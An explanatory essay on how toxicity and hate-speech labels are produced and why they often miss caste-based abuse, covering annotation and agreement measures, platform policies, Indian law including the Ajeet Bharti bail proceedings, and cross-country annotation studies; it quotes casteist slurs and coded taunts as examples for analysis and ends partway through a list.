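# Cultural and Caste Bias in Toxicity Labels, and the Problem of Defining Offensive Content Across Communities

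## How text gets labelled toxic, and what caste is

A toxicity label is a judgement, by a person or a machine, that a text is rude, abusive or harmful. Social media companies, newspapers and forum owners use these labels to decide which comments to hide. Developers of language models use them to filter the text a model learns from and to grade its output. Machines learn to label text from examples that people, called annotators, have labelled. Annotators disagree, often for reasons related to where they live and which group they belong to. In South Asia and its diaspora, one such reason is caste, an inherited, ranked social identity. An outsider may not notice that a text refers to caste.

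*Caste-hate speech* (Shanmugavelan, 2021), a report for the International Dalit Solidarity Network, describes how activists began to see the reply "OK Bhimer" under posts against caste discrimination. "Bhim" is short for Bhimrao Ambedkar, the philosopher and lawmaker whom many Dalits regard as their leader, so a Dalit reader sees a jeer at his followers. (Dalit is the name chosen by many people from castes that others historically treated as "untouchable".) Most people online would take the phrase for a misspelling of "OK boomer", a stock phrase for dismissing an older person's outdated opinion. Two activists, Suman Saurabh and Riya Singh, raised the phrase with Twitter and got no response.

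### The steps of labelling

Labelling starts from a written definition. The best-known one appears in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, the public page of a free service that has scored comments for publishers and researchers since 2017. It defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. The service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, though Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as its last day. (Jigsaw is the Google subsidiary that runs it.)

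"OK Bhimer" fits this definition badly. It isn't rude on its face, and whether it drives someone away depends on who reads it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out more generally that the definition treats a reader's reaction as a property of the text. They also found that the public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave, while the instructions let annotators mark a comment toxic if it meets either condition. So an annotator who pictured a Dalit reader could have marked "OK Bhimer" toxic, even though it doesn't meet the public definition.

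Dataset builders then have to choose which posts to label. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) cites a figure that harmful posts make up no more than about 3% of tweets, so annotators working through a random sample would spend nearly all their time on harmless text. To avoid this, some dataset builders search for words and political topics already known to attract abuse. Others label a small random sample, then use the keywords and user names in it to find similar posts. With either method, a taunt like "OK Bhimer" is unlikely to get into the dataset unless someone already knows to look for it.

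If the reply does get through and five annotators see only its two words, most of them will have little basis for judging it. Knowing that it sat under a post against caste discrimination would help a good deal. But Garg and colleagues call background information about speakers a double-edged sword, because it can show that an offensive-looking remark is harmless and can also stir an annotator's prejudice against the speaker's group.

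Suppose two of the five recognise the taunt and three do not. Dataset builders commonly keep only the majority's answer, so the post enters the data as an example of harmless text. Developers train a model on many such merged labels. The model learns which words and combinations of words go with which label, and it gives any new text a score between 0 and 1. Hartmann and colleagues explain that this score does not correspond to how severe a comment is or to how many annotators would agree about it.

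The last step is to apply a threshold, the score above which a system acts on the text. Discourse, a program for running online forums, lets an administrator set a threshold for each of several categories, such as insult, threat and identity attack, and automatically flags posts that score above it. Lowering a threshold flags more abuse but also more harmless text, and raising it flags less of both. Marking harmless text as harmful is called over-flagging, or a false positive, and failing to mark harmful text is called under-protection, or a false negative.

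Choosing the right threshold can balance these errors only if the scores put posts in roughly the right order. A Dalit woman might post a complaint that quotes, word for word, the abuse she has received. A model might score her complaint at 0.9 because of the quoted words, and the taunt "OK Bhimer" at 0.1. Any threshold low enough to catch the taunt would then remove the complaint as well.

### Toxic, offensive, abusive and hateful

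People use these four words loosely, and they overlap, but each picks out something different.

"Shut up, nobody asked you" is toxic by Perspective's definition because it is rude and may well make someone leave the discussion. It is not hate speech, since it doesn't attack anyone for belonging to a group.

Offensiveness depends on how the audience feels. *NLP-Based Review for Toxic Comment Detection Tailored to the Chinese Cyberspace* (2026) gives the example of severe but rational criticism, which can offend without being toxic. A historian who argues, courteously and with evidence, that a revered king was a murderer will offend the king's admirers.

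*Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) distinguishes abusive language from offensive language by its intention. Swearing at a stranger is abusive, but shouting the same words at a jammed printer is not, even if it offends someone nearby.

Speech is classed as hateful because of its link to a group. The annotator instructions for *ParsHate* (2026), a dataset of Persian tweets, give a tweet that calls one named man idiotic as an example of offensive but not hateful speech. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) analyses twenty definitions and draws much the same distinction. Content that conveys malevolent intentions towards a person or group is offensive. It becomes hate speech when the motive is some inherent characteristic that the speaker attributes to the group and its members.

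On this account, all hate speech is offensive, but it need not sound rude. "Families from that colony are happiest sweeping, so why confuse them with college?" contains no insult and could pass for kindness. An annotator who applied Perspective's definition strictly might well not label it toxic. *ParsHate* has a separate category, implicit hate, for text that expresses hate without hateful words.

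Researchers have not settled how the categories nest. Pachinger, Hanbury and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Disambiguating the Definitions of Abusive, Offensive, Toxic, and Uncivil Comments*, compared 23 papers and found contradictory definitions. In one paper toxic speech is a kind of offensive speech, in another the reverse is true, and elsewhere two of the terms are synonyms. This causes problems when someone combines datasets. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection in African languages, sorts tweets into hate, abuse and neutral, and its abuse category includes everything that is merely offensive. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), abusive language includes disrespectful terms for people based on their social background. A caste name used as an insult could therefore count as hate in one dataset and abuse in the other, even if the annotators agreed about what the speaker meant.

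Garg and colleagues use "toxic speech" as the umbrella term and "hate speech" for one narrower part of it, which is probably the least confusing usage. Some commercial tools make a similar distinction. Google Cloud's *Moderate text* has one category for rude or disrespectful content and another, "Derogatory", for comments that target identity.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually report how often their annotators gave the same text the same label, which they call inter-annotator agreement. The obvious measure is a percentage. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, reject it because nobody can tell what a given percentage means without knowing how much agreement would arise by luck. Their preferred measure, Krippendorff's alpha, builds that in:

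alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the labels might as well have come from a lottery.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example in which Meg and Owen each label ten items 0 or 1. If 1 stands for "toxic", Meg marks two items toxic and Owen marks four, but only one item is on both lists. They disagree on four of the ten items, so the observed disagreement is 0.4. The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two labels differ when drawn at random, without replacement, from all twenty. Six of those labels are "toxic" and fourteen are "not toxic", so the probability is 2 × 6 × 14 ÷ (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is then 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.442, or about 0.095, which means that their 60 per cent agreement is barely better than chance.

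The correction matters most when toxic posts are rare. Suppose two annotators read the same 100 posts and each marks three as toxic, but they never mark the same post. They agree on 94 of the 100 posts without ever agreeing that a post is toxic. Alpha is slightly below zero.

Social scientists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.8, and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. I would be wary of reading too much into a low or high alpha for toxicity labels.

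A low alpha can result from careless annotators, vague instructions, or two groups of careful people reading the same words differently. The formula cannot separate these causes because it treats annotators as interchangeable. A high alpha can result from annotators missing the same things, as when all five catch the swearing but overlook the caste taunts. Hayes and Krippendorff want agreement to be evidence that other observers would produce the same data, but here that depends on whether those observers include any Dalits.

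### What caste is

People inherit their caste, and the rank that comes with it, at birth. The English word covers two South Asian ideas. Varna is a scheme of four broad categories in Hindu tradition, with the priestly Brahmins at the top. Jati is the particular community that a family belongs to and usually marries within, often one with a traditional occupation. There are thousands of caste identities, and *Re-contextualizing Fairness in NLP* (Bhatt, Dev and colleagues, 2022) notes that no authoritative source lists them all. This is an early obstacle for anyone compiling a list of caste insults.

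The ranking draws on ideas of purity and pollution. Dominant castes regarded work with human waste, corpses, dead animals and leather as polluting, and believed that the workers' children inherited the impurity whatever work they did themselves. They placed these communities outside the four varnas and treated them as "untouchable". Many members now call themselves Dalits, a word that originally meant broken or crushed and has come to express the communities' growing power.

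Indian law uses the term Scheduled Castes for the communities that the state lists for special protection. An order of 1950 names 1,109 of them, and the 2011 census counted about 201 million members, roughly a sixth of the population. A parallel category, the Scheduled Tribes, covers indigenous peoples, also known as Adivasis. India reserves places in education and public employment for both groups, a policy known as reservation.

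Reservation is a frequent pretext for abuse. In March 2020 a Twitter user wrote that the coronavirus should strike Dalits and Adivasis first, since they demanded reservation in everything. Riya Singh, one of the activists who complained about "OK Bhimer", told Shanmugavelan that any debate about reservation is a form of caste-hate speech, because it makes Dalits repeatedly defend a constitutional right. A moderation rule based on her view would remove ordinary arguments about public policy, but exempting the whole subject would leave the coronavirus post up.

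Caste exists beyond Hinduism and South Asia. Christians and Muslims in the region also have castes, and emigrants have carried caste to Britain, North America and elsewhere. Other societies have comparable groups, such as the Burakumin in Japan and the Baekjeong in Korea. The United Nations uses the term "discrimination based on work and descent" to cover caste and other inherited status.

A speaker can refer to caste without naming it. Surnames and jobs often indicate a person's caste, and the name of a street or settlement can too, because in many villages Dalits live in a separate quarter. In Bangladesh, a young man from a Dalit community known for leatherwork announced on Facebook that he was starting an online business. Commenters called him "Muchir Chele", a cobbler's son, and told him to go and mend shoes on the street. An annotator from elsewhere might see this as snobbery about a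 trade, aimed at one person, and mark it as offensive but not hateful. But Muchi is also the name of a caste, and a reader who knows that would understand the comment as telling him to return to the social position he was born into.

Casteist remarks phrased as compliments are even harder to detect. Savita Ali, a Dalit lawyer in India, described colleagues who pretend to be surprised by her lighter skin and tell her she doesn't look like a Dalit, a remark with no word that a keyword list would flag.

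Toxicity labels affect whether posts by someone like Ali stay up, and whether the abuse beneath them does. Abuse that stays up can silence people even when moderators delete nothing. Mohini Bala, another activist, stopped sharing pictures and family details because of trolls, and some Dalit women post only under assumed identities. The labels also affect language models. Developers who used Perspective's scores to remove toxic text from training data also removed harmless text that Perspective had wrongly flagged, and a model evaluated with the same scores is not penalised for a taunt that Perspective cannot recognise.

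## Which groups the rules protect, and how caste is defined

A definition of hate speech has to specify what counts as an attack and which groups it covers. Most definitions specify the groups by listing protected characteristics, which are attributes such as race, religion and disability that people may not attack others for. "Cyclists are vermin" and "Dalits are vermin" are the same kind of attack, but under a definition that lists caste and not cycling, only the second is hate speech.

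If caste isn't on the list of protected characteristics, a moderator who sees "Dalits are vermin" can leave it up, remove it as ordinary abuse, or treat it as an attack on another listed characteristic, such as ethnicity. Facebook's moderators were in this position for years. Kain, Narayan and colleagues (2021) found in *Online caste-hate speech* that the company added caste to its list on 31 August 2018, twelve years after entering India. An annotator using the older list would have had good reason to mark the sentence as offensive but not hateful, and it would have gone into the dataset alongside insults to unprotected groups such as cyclists.

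### Caste inside a broader word

Many lists of protected characteristics omit caste but contain a word that might include it. The United Nations strategy on hate speech includes "descent", which the UN committee that monitors the convention against racial discrimination interprets as covering caste. In 2002 the committee asked states to act against the spread of ideas of caste superiority and inferiority. India has ratified the convention, but its government considers caste outside the convention's scope, according to Kain and colleagues, so under the government's interpretation "descent" does not protect Dalits.

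Britain has had similar trouble with "race". The Equality Act 2010 treated caste as an aspect of race. Some Hindus and Sikhs from dominant castes campaigned against this, and after a public consultation in 2017 the government announced that it would remove the word "caste" from the Act. Shanmugavelan notes that guidance for hate crime prosecutors nevertheless recognised caste as a protected characteristic.

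Ethnicity is a worse fit for caste. Among Tamils in Sri Lanka, the Vellalars are traditionally landowners, while custom assigns the Pallars menial work such as sanitation. An annotator asked whether a Vellalar's sneer at a Pallar attacks the target's ethnicity could reasonably answer no, because both are Tamil.

YouTube's *Hate speech policy* still listed caste separately in September 2024, but now groups it with other categories under "Caste, Ethnicity, or Race". The change does not necessarily affect what moderators remove, but anyone who counts violations by entry can no longer tell whether the rule catches any caste abuse.

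An open-ended list avoids some of these problems. Google's *Hate speech*, a short definition on the company's help site, lists caste and ten other characteristics, then adds any other characteristic associated with systemic discrimination or marginalisation. This protects groups that the drafters forgot, but moderators can only apply it if they know that a group has suffered systemic discrimination. Naming caste is still useful, because a moderator who has never heard of it would get little from the general phrase alone.

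### A definition written for caste

In a report for the International Dalit Solidarity Network (IDSN), Shanmugavelan proposes a definition of caste-hate speech that covers much more than attacks. It includes all forms of communication, including behaviour, codes, signs and memes, that "manifest hierarchies, invoke humiliation, serve to dehumanise, incite discrimination ..." on the basis of caste identity. Shanmugavelan adds that such communication is "often" a source of physical, mental or material violence, so an annotator would not need to show that violence followed.

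Facebook, by contrast, has narrowed its definition of hate speech. According to a history by the think tank The Future of Free Speech (2023), the company's first Community Standards described hate speech as "singling out" people on the basis of nine characteristics. A year later, Facebook changed this to "attacks". Meta's *Hateful conduct*, the current rule for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, covers direct attacks on people, not on concepts or institutions. The table compares the six parts of the IDSN definition with the nearest parts of that rule.

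| IDSN definition | Nearest part of Meta's rule |
|---|---|
| Manifests hierarchies | Bans references to Dalits as menial labourers, and unsupported comparisons of groups' inherent intelligence. There is no general ban on ranking castes. |
| Invokes humiliation | Bans slurs, and serious insults about character, intelligence, worth or dirtiness. |
| Dehumanises | Bans comparisons to animals, microbes and subhuman beings. |
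| Incites discrimination | Bans calls for political, economic or social exclusion, and for segregation. |
| Degrades self-worth | No test of the effect on the target. |
| Perpetuates discrimination | No general equivalent. Meta may remove attacks on practices or beliefs if they are likely to contribute to imminent harm, intimidation or discrimination. |

The two come closest on dehumanisation and calls to discriminate. Much of their disagreement is over less dramatic conduct. Shanmugavelan describes a doctoral student in Britain who took a part-time job supervising the car park at a Hindu temple. The priest asked about his caste in public and, when he refused to answer, made enquiries and began calling him by his caste name in front of others. The student gave up the job. If the priest had done this on Facebook, the IDSN definition would clearly have covered it, as would a ban on "singling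 out" people by caste. Under a direct-attack rule, the outcome would depend largely on whether the moderator regarded that caste name as a slur.

Humiliation and lost self-worth are effects on a person, while most of Meta's categories describe the content of a message. Annotators can check fairly easily whether a post compares people to rats. To decide whether it humiliates them, an annotator has to know, or imagine, how those people would take it. Labeling by effect would probably lower agreement among annotators from different castes, but it would also let them record the remark that a Dalit lawyer "doesn't look like a Dalit", which the direct-attack rule doesn't obviously cover.

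The definition is broad enough to cover an advertisement seeking a Brahmin bride and a schoolbook diagram of the four varnas, since both manifest a hierarchy. It might also cover a Dalit woman's account of how her neighbours treat her. It has no exception for people who repeat abusive speech to condemn it, whereas Meta allows this if the speaker's intention is clear. These are not serious faults in a document meant to show how everyday talk keeps caste going, but annotators would need more guidance to label posts with the definition.

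Some of that guidance could come from the report's scale of severity, which runs from discriminatory speech and trolling, through indirect discrimination and the humiliation of a person or group, to incitement to hatred and finally incitement to violence and killing. A dataset builder could record the level and let each user of the data decide where removal should begin. A user who followed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement, would begin near the top of the scale.

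### The Centre for Internet and Society's study

Kain and colleagues wrote their study for the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation. They interviewed twelve scholars and activists from marginalised castes and tribes, ten of them Dalits, and reviewed the rules of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and the audio service Clubhouse. They chose the interviewees deliberately, and many had prominent, assertive profiles online, so the interviews are good evidence of what kinds of abuse exist but not of how common each kind is. Shanmugavelan also reviewed the study and wrote its preface, so the study's support for the IDSN definition isn't fully independent.

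Interviewees described many open slurs, but also abuse that a moderator could take for opinion. A common example was "quotawala", roughly "quota person", for someone who has benefited from reservation. The word implies that the person didn't earn their college place or job. Several interviewees had been told to go back where they came from, which they understood as an order to return to their caste's traditional work. A man from a tribal community was told to go back to the jungle. An earlier survey by Equality Labs, an American activist organisation, found that 40% of the casteist hate speech it encountered on Facebook concerned reservation.

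One interviewee defined caste-hate speech more broadly, to include any remark meant to dismiss his arguments without considering them. This is understandable if people answer his arguments by mentioning his surname. But his definition, though a fair description of the harm, wouldn't work as a rule, because a moderator can hardly remove a reply for failing to engage with an argument.

The review of the rules found that the platforms were late to address caste. Twitter added caste to its list of protected characteristics in January 2020 and to its rule on slurs that December. The earliest archived version of YouTube's policy, from November 2019, already included it. In 2020 Facebook added casteist examples to its list of dehumanising comparisons, removed them within months without explanation, and restored them in January 2021.

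A rule is also of limited use if people can't cite it when they report a post. Facebook's reporting form let users choose caste as the reason for a complaint. Twitter's form still showed the old list, without caste, and YouTube's didn't show the protected characteristics at all. Interviewees said they found abuse based on race or gender easier to report. None of the three companies published figures for caste, so outsiders couldn't tell how many casteist posts were removed or how many were restored on appeal.

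### What the rules say now

Meta relaxed its hate speech rules in January 2025 but kept caste on the list of protected characteristics (The Intercept, 2025). The more severe tier of the current rules bans references to Dalits as menial labourers, which it lists in the same item as Holocaust denial and Blackface. It also bans hoping that a protected group will catch a disease, which would cover the 2020 post wishing the coronavirus on Dalits and Adivasis.

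Whether this protects anyone depends on what the moderator knows. The "Muchir Chele" comment told a young Bangladeshi to go and mend shoes. A moderator who recognises the caste name in it could treat the comment as a reference to a Dalit as a menial labourer, which is one of the more severe violations. A moderator who doesn't recognise the name would read the comment as an insult to a cobbler and probably leave it up, because Meta protects occupation only when a speaker mentions it together with a protected characteristic. The rule allows Meta to treat certain words as proxies for a protected characteristic, "based on local nuance", but it doesn't list them.

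The rule is also unclear about reservation. It permits attacks on institutions, which would seem to allow "abolish reservation". But it also bans calls to exclude a group economically, which it defines to include denying access to economic entitlements. Read literally, that could ban a demand to end reserved government jobs. Meta presumably doesn't intend to ban one side of a long-running argument in Indian politics, but an annotator with only the rule's text would have to guess.

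An older version of Meta's rule banned expressions about being better or worse than another protected group, with the example "I believe that males are superior to females". The current version has no such ban. This is a loss for caste, because ranking distinguishes caste from most other group memberships. "Brahmins are simply a better sort of people than Dalits" would have broken the older rule. It contains no slur and no call to exclude anyone, so to remove it under the current rule, a moderator would have to treat it as an insult about Dalits' character or worth.

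YouTube comes closer to covering such claims. In its *FAQs* about the update that added caste, YouTube said it would remove claims that a group is superior if they were made to justify discrimination. Elsewhere, it lists calling a protected group inherently inferior as a common form of online hate. The sentence about Brahmins seems to fit this second description, although a moderator looking for a justification of discrimination might still allow it.

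Kain and colleagues' record of X's rules ends in August 2021, when the company was still called Twitter. At that date, its rule listed caste and prohibited incitement, dehumanisation and calls for segregation. The company has since changed owners, so the 2021 text is weak evidence of what X prohibits today.

### Protecting every caste, or only some

A rule that simply lists "caste" protects Brahmins and Dalits equally from caste abuse. Section 153A of the Indian Penal Code worked the same way, making it a crime to promote hatred or ill-will between castes.

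India also has an asymmetric law, the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes (Prevention of Atrocities) Act of 1989. Section 3(1)(r) makes it a crime to insult or intimidate a member of these groups within public view, with intent to humiliate. Section 3(1)(s) covers abusing a member by caste name within public view. Other provisions cover promoting ill-will against the groups and showing disrespect for a dead person they hold in high regard. The latter could apply to insults to Ambedkar. Only someone from outside the Scheduled Castes and Tribes can commit these offences.

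The courts have had to interpret "public view". In 2020 the Supreme Court held that an insult inside a house, with no witnesses, was not an offence under the Act. The test is whether other people see or hear the insult. Kain and colleagues cite a Delhi High Court decision that an online post can be in public view even if its author has restricted who may read it.

The symmetric design is much easier for annotators to apply, because they can see that a post attacks people for their caste without finding out which list the target's caste is on or which caste an anonymous author belongs to. It also protects people whom the Act leaves out. One interviewee in the 2021 study described how people in Rajasthan insult the Mali community, which belongs to the Other Backward Classes, a separate official category of disadvantaged groups. The Act also excludes Dalit Christians and Muslims, because Indian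 law limits Scheduled Caste status to Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists. A Nepali Dalit abused by an Indian commenter may belong to a caste that is not on any Indian list.

Fairness is another argument for protecting every caste. If it is wrong to degrade people for an inherited status, it seems wrong whatever the status. A platform that protected only some castes would also have to decide which ones in each country and defend each choice.

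The case for rules that treat caste insults differently depending on their target is that the insults do different amounts of harm. Telling a Dalit to go back to sweeping invokes a system that confined the target's ancestors to that work and punished them for leaving it. An insult to a Brahmin may be ugly, but it has no comparable system behind it.

People with more power can also turn a symmetric rule against those it should help. "Brahmins have kept us out of temples for centuries" is both a complaint about discrimination and a negative generalisation about a caste. The 2021 study reproduces a tweet urging people to mass-report an anti-caste activist's account to silence him. Interviewees said they avoided reporting abuse because they feared the authorities might blame them instead. Kain and colleagues add that critics have widely accused the Indian authorities of misusing the Penal Code's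 speech provisions, including section 153A, against political dissenters and critics of religion.

I find the argument from unequal harm persuasive for criminal law, where a court can establish who the parties are. It is harder to apply to labelling, because annotators usually can't. Meta's rule is a partial compromise. Its list treats all castes alike, but its examples name Dalits, and it describes slurs as words often tied to historical discrimination, oppression and violence. A moderator who follows that description would treat an anti-Dalit slur more severely than a rude word for Brahmins, without looking up anyone's caste.

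### The Ajeet Bharti case

Court proceedings in Delhi in 2026 give an example of caste abuse based on a claim about rank. On 22 August the YouTuber Ajeet Bharti uploaded an episode of his programme in which he spoke about Chandrashekhar Azad, a Dalit leader and member of parliament. Someone online had suggested that Bharti's married sister should marry Azad. Jha (2026), in *Ajeet Bharti invoked caste superiority with the aim to humiliate Chandrashekhar Azad*, reports that the Delhi High Court focused on Bharti's remark that before Azad could ask to marry a "savarna" woman (one from the castes inside the four varnas), he would need to "make himself worthy enough".

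An official of Azad's party complained, and the next day the police registered a case under the Atrocities Act and other laws, including section 196 of the criminal code that replaced the Penal Code in 2024. Section 196 succeeded the symmetric section 153A, so the case involves both designs.

Bharti asked for anticipatory bail, which protects a person from arrest in advance. The Atrocities Act bars it if the accusations show an offence prima facie, meaning on their face, before a trial has tested them. On 7 September the trial court refused bail because Bharti's comments on an MP's caste and fitness to marry appeared, prima facie, to break section 3(1)(r), according to the legal news site LiveLaw. On 24 September Justice Saurabh Banerjee of the High Court also refused, finding a prima facie case under both 3(1)(r) and 3(1)(s), according to Webindia123's *Delhi HC denies anticipatory bail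 to YouTuber Ajeet Bharti* (2026).

Bharti disputes the allegations. His counsel told the trial court that he had not abused any caste or community and had been replying to one commenter after a grave provocation (Jha, 2026, *Delhi court rejects Ajeet Bharti's anticipatory bail plea in SC/ST Act case*). In the High Court, the defence added that he opposed caste discrimination, and it asked the judge to consider the remarks in their full context.

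Justice Banerjee had the video and a transcript, and wasn't persuaded. He found that Bharti had invoked caste identity repeatedly rather than in stray remarks, and that the reference to marriage evoked old ideas about the ranking of castes. He also pointed out that the alleged provocation had not come from Azad.

These were findings at the bail stage, and neither court has convicted Bharti. Tripathi explains in *Bar on pre-arrest bail to operate under SC/ST Act* that the Supreme Court does not allow judges at this stage to weigh the evidence or conduct a "mini trial". In 2026 the Supreme Court also warned against applying the bar in a "mechanical manner", according to NDTV. To convict under section 3(1)(r), a court would have to find a clear intention to humiliate the victim because of caste, a requirement the Supreme Court stressed in a ruling summarised by SCC Online. Bharti's case appears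 to have had no later ruling by early December 2026.

How an annotator would have judged the remark matters more here than the legal outcome. The remark clearly fits the IDSN definition, because telling a man he must become worthy of a higher-caste woman displays a hierarchy. Meta's rule is much harder to apply, because the remark contains no slur, no comparison to an animal and no explicit call to exclude anyone. One moderator could call it an insult about worthlessness, but another could reply that people say "worthy enough" of any unwelcome suitor. The older ban on claims of being better or worse would have made the decision easier.

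Suppose a Dalit commentator had said the same thing about a Brahmin politician and a Dalit woman. The Atrocities Act would not apply. The two remarks would be equivalent under Meta's list, and most annotators using it would treat them alike, even though nobody has traditionally regarded Brahmins as unworthy of Dalit brides.

### Caste in dataset codebooks

Dataset builders face these choices when they write a codebook, the document that tells annotators which labels to use and when. The ComMA dataset, which contains social media comments in several languages spoken in India, has a separate "casteist/classist" label. A Bengali hate speech dataset instead includes caste as one of many attributes in its definition of hate.

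A separate label for caste makes annotators consider it for every comment and lets users of the data pull out the casteist examples. If caste is only one item in a long definition, annotators may not think of it unless a comment mentions it openly. Unless they also record the target group, a casteist post gets the same label as an attack on a religion, and nobody can tell from the labels how many examples of caste abuse the dataset contains.

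Combining caste and class in one label helps annotators agree even when they read an insult differently. An annotator who takes "go and mend shoes" for snobbery about a trade and one who recognises the caste name would both choose "casteist/classist". But the dataset would not show which reading was right, and a model trained on it might learn mostly from insults about poverty. A dataset builder who wanted to study caste would do better to use separate labels for caste and class, with a third option for "could be either".

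Recording the target group would also ease the dispute over symmetry. Annotators could mark every attack based on caste and note, where they can tell, which caste it is aimed at. A platform could then use the whole set to protect all castes, or select from it to give priority to Dalits.

### Why a list of words is not enough

Caste is hard to cover with a list of forbidden words, though such a list would be much simpler to give to annotators or a filter. Nobody has a full list of the thousands of caste names, and each may have several spellings in Latin letters.

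Compiling the list would be easier than applying it, because many caste names are also surnames, names of occupations or ordinary words. "Mali" is the name of a community in Rajasthan, a Hindi word for a gardener and the name of a country in West Africa. "Bhangi" is the name of a caste and also a slur that people in Pakistan use for sanitation workers. If 10,000 posts contained a name on the list and 300 of them were abusive, deleting every match would also remove 9,700 harmless posts, many of them written by people the list was meant to protect, about their own families.

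The same list would miss a good deal of abuse. One interviewee explained that people insult Malis by calling them "Kandha", a local word for onion, which few compilers would think to include. Others write "Dull-it" for Dalit, or call members of the Pasmanda movement, which represents Dalit Muslims, "Pasanda", the name of a meat dish. "Bhimte" is a distortion of "Jai Bhim", a greeting Ambedkar's admirers use to honour him. An interviewee whose caste name is also the word for dirt in his language said that people use it to insult the whole community.

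Some remarks, such as "Go back to the jungle", contain no special word. In Bharti's remark about marriage, the only caste term named the higher-ranking group, so a list of anti-Dalit words would not have flagged it.

A definition can help annotators focus on what the speaker conveys about caste, and a regional glossary can help them recognize that a word such as "onion" sometimes has another meaning. Both need regular revision. One interviewee said that abusers twist words to escape legal punishment, so an effective glossary would give them a reason to invent new ones.

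## How judgements of offence differ between countries

People in different countries often label the same post differently, even when using the same definition. Three studies published between 2023 and 2025 gave identical material to people in several countries, and all found national or regional differences. It is harder to say how much of the difference comes from the countries themselves, because two groups from the same town would also disagree about some posts.

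### The same posts in different countries

CREHate is a set of 1,580 English posts, each labelled by people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, took 980 of the posts from an existing, mostly American collection. To find the remaining 600, they asked people in the other four countries which groups are targets of hate there and what words attackers use, then searched Reddit and news organisations' YouTube channels for those terms. Five annotators in each country read the United Nations definition of hate speech and marked each post as hate or not, and the majority vote became that country's label.

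The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts. On another 25.5%, one country's label differed from the other four. Among pairs of countries, the labels from Australia and Britain differed least, on 16.3% of posts, and those from Singapore and South Africa differed most, on 26%.

In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2025) adapted this design to memes and to languages other than English. They collected 300 memes from an English-language website, translated the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and had two native speakers check each translation. At least five people in each of the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China labelled every meme in their own language. On average, two countries' labels matched on 74% of memes. Agreement was highest between the United States and Germany (78%) and lowest between the United States and India (67%).

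Some of this disagreement comes from a difference in strictness. The Indian annotators labelled 60% of the memes hateful and the Americans 51%. If both groups had ranked the memes in the same order, they would have disagreed on only 9% of them. They disagreed on 33%, so strictness can't explain most of the disagreement.

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries in eight regions for *D3CODE*. Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and at least three people in every region rated each of the 4,554 comments. The researchers took the comments from Jigsaw's public datasets and chose half of them because Jigsaw's annotators had tended to disagree about them, so *D3CODE* probably overstates how much people disagree about ordinary comments.

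*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, a companion paper by Davani, Díaz and colleagues, contains the main analysis of these ratings. On a scale starting at 0, average scores were highest in the Arab countries (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and the East Asian group of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam (both 0.80). The differences were statistically significant for 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. China was an outlier, with an average below 0.6, but the regional differences remained when the researchers excluded it.

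Half the participants received a written definition of extremely offensive language, and the rest relied on their own idea of it. The definition reduced the differences between regions but did not remove them.

### What people disagree about

Lee and colleagues read 400 of the 692 posts whose labels differed between countries and assigned each a likely reason for the difference. They attributed 44.3% of these cases to ambiguity and 37.5% to subjectivity. The most common specific reason was sarcasm, followed by annotators' opinions on divisive topics.

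Two of the researchers assigned these reasons by reading the posts, without asking the annotators. Before discussing their answers, they agreed only moderately (0.556 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does). The percentages are informed guesses about why a post might divide people, and they don't show that sarcasm causes more disagreement between countries than within them.

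The evidence that local references cause disagreement is more direct. One CREHate post is a racist joke about trees in Harlem, and it makes little sense to a reader who doesn't know that Harlem is a historically Black part of New York. Four countries labelled it hateful, but South Africa did not, although 77% of its annotators were Black. Australian annotators answered "I don't know" for about 14% of their labels on South African posts, compared with 5% on Australian ones. In Multi3Hate, only the German annotators found hate in a meme about arriving in Cologne in time for New Year. The caption alludes to the mass assaults there on 31 December 2015, which started a bitter argument over refugees.

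Annotators don't always say when they don't understand a message. In D3CODE, people in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose "I do not understand this message" about 6% of the time, while people in sub-Saharan Africa and East Asia chose it about 2% of the time. Readers in Ghana and Vietnam seem unlikely to have understood English-language comment threads better than Canadians did, so some of them may have guessed. If so, part of the apparent difference in values between regions comes from how willing annotators were to say they didn't understand.

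Disagreement between countries also varies by topic. D3CODE's regions differed most over comments that mention a social group, such as Muslims or transgender people. In Multi3Hate, average agreement was 78% for memes about religion and 61% for the LGBTQ+ category. That category contains just 19 memes, all on transgender topics, and the United States and China agreed on only eight of them (42%).

The United States and India differed often, so Bui and colleagues asked seven bilingual people with ties to both countries to explain each disagreement. One said that in America a meme could seem to mock immigrants or people of colour, but that brown people are not a marginalised group in India. Another thought that a joke about a father disciplining his children would insult the father in India, where he is the patriarch. The researchers classed 84.6% of the explanations as cultural, 10.3% as ambiguity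 and 5.2% as translation errors.

The 84.6% figure is probably too high. A person asked why Indians and Americans disagreed about a meme will look for a cultural reason, and can usually find one even if other annotators from the two countries would have agreed.

### Moral values

Davani and colleagues wanted to know what lay behind the regional averages, so after the rating task they gave participants the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. It has 36 statements, such as "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard". The answers give each person a score from 1 to 5 on six values:

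- Care: avoiding physical and emotional harm to others.
- Equality: equal treatment and equal outcomes.
- Proportionality: rewards that match merit or contribution.
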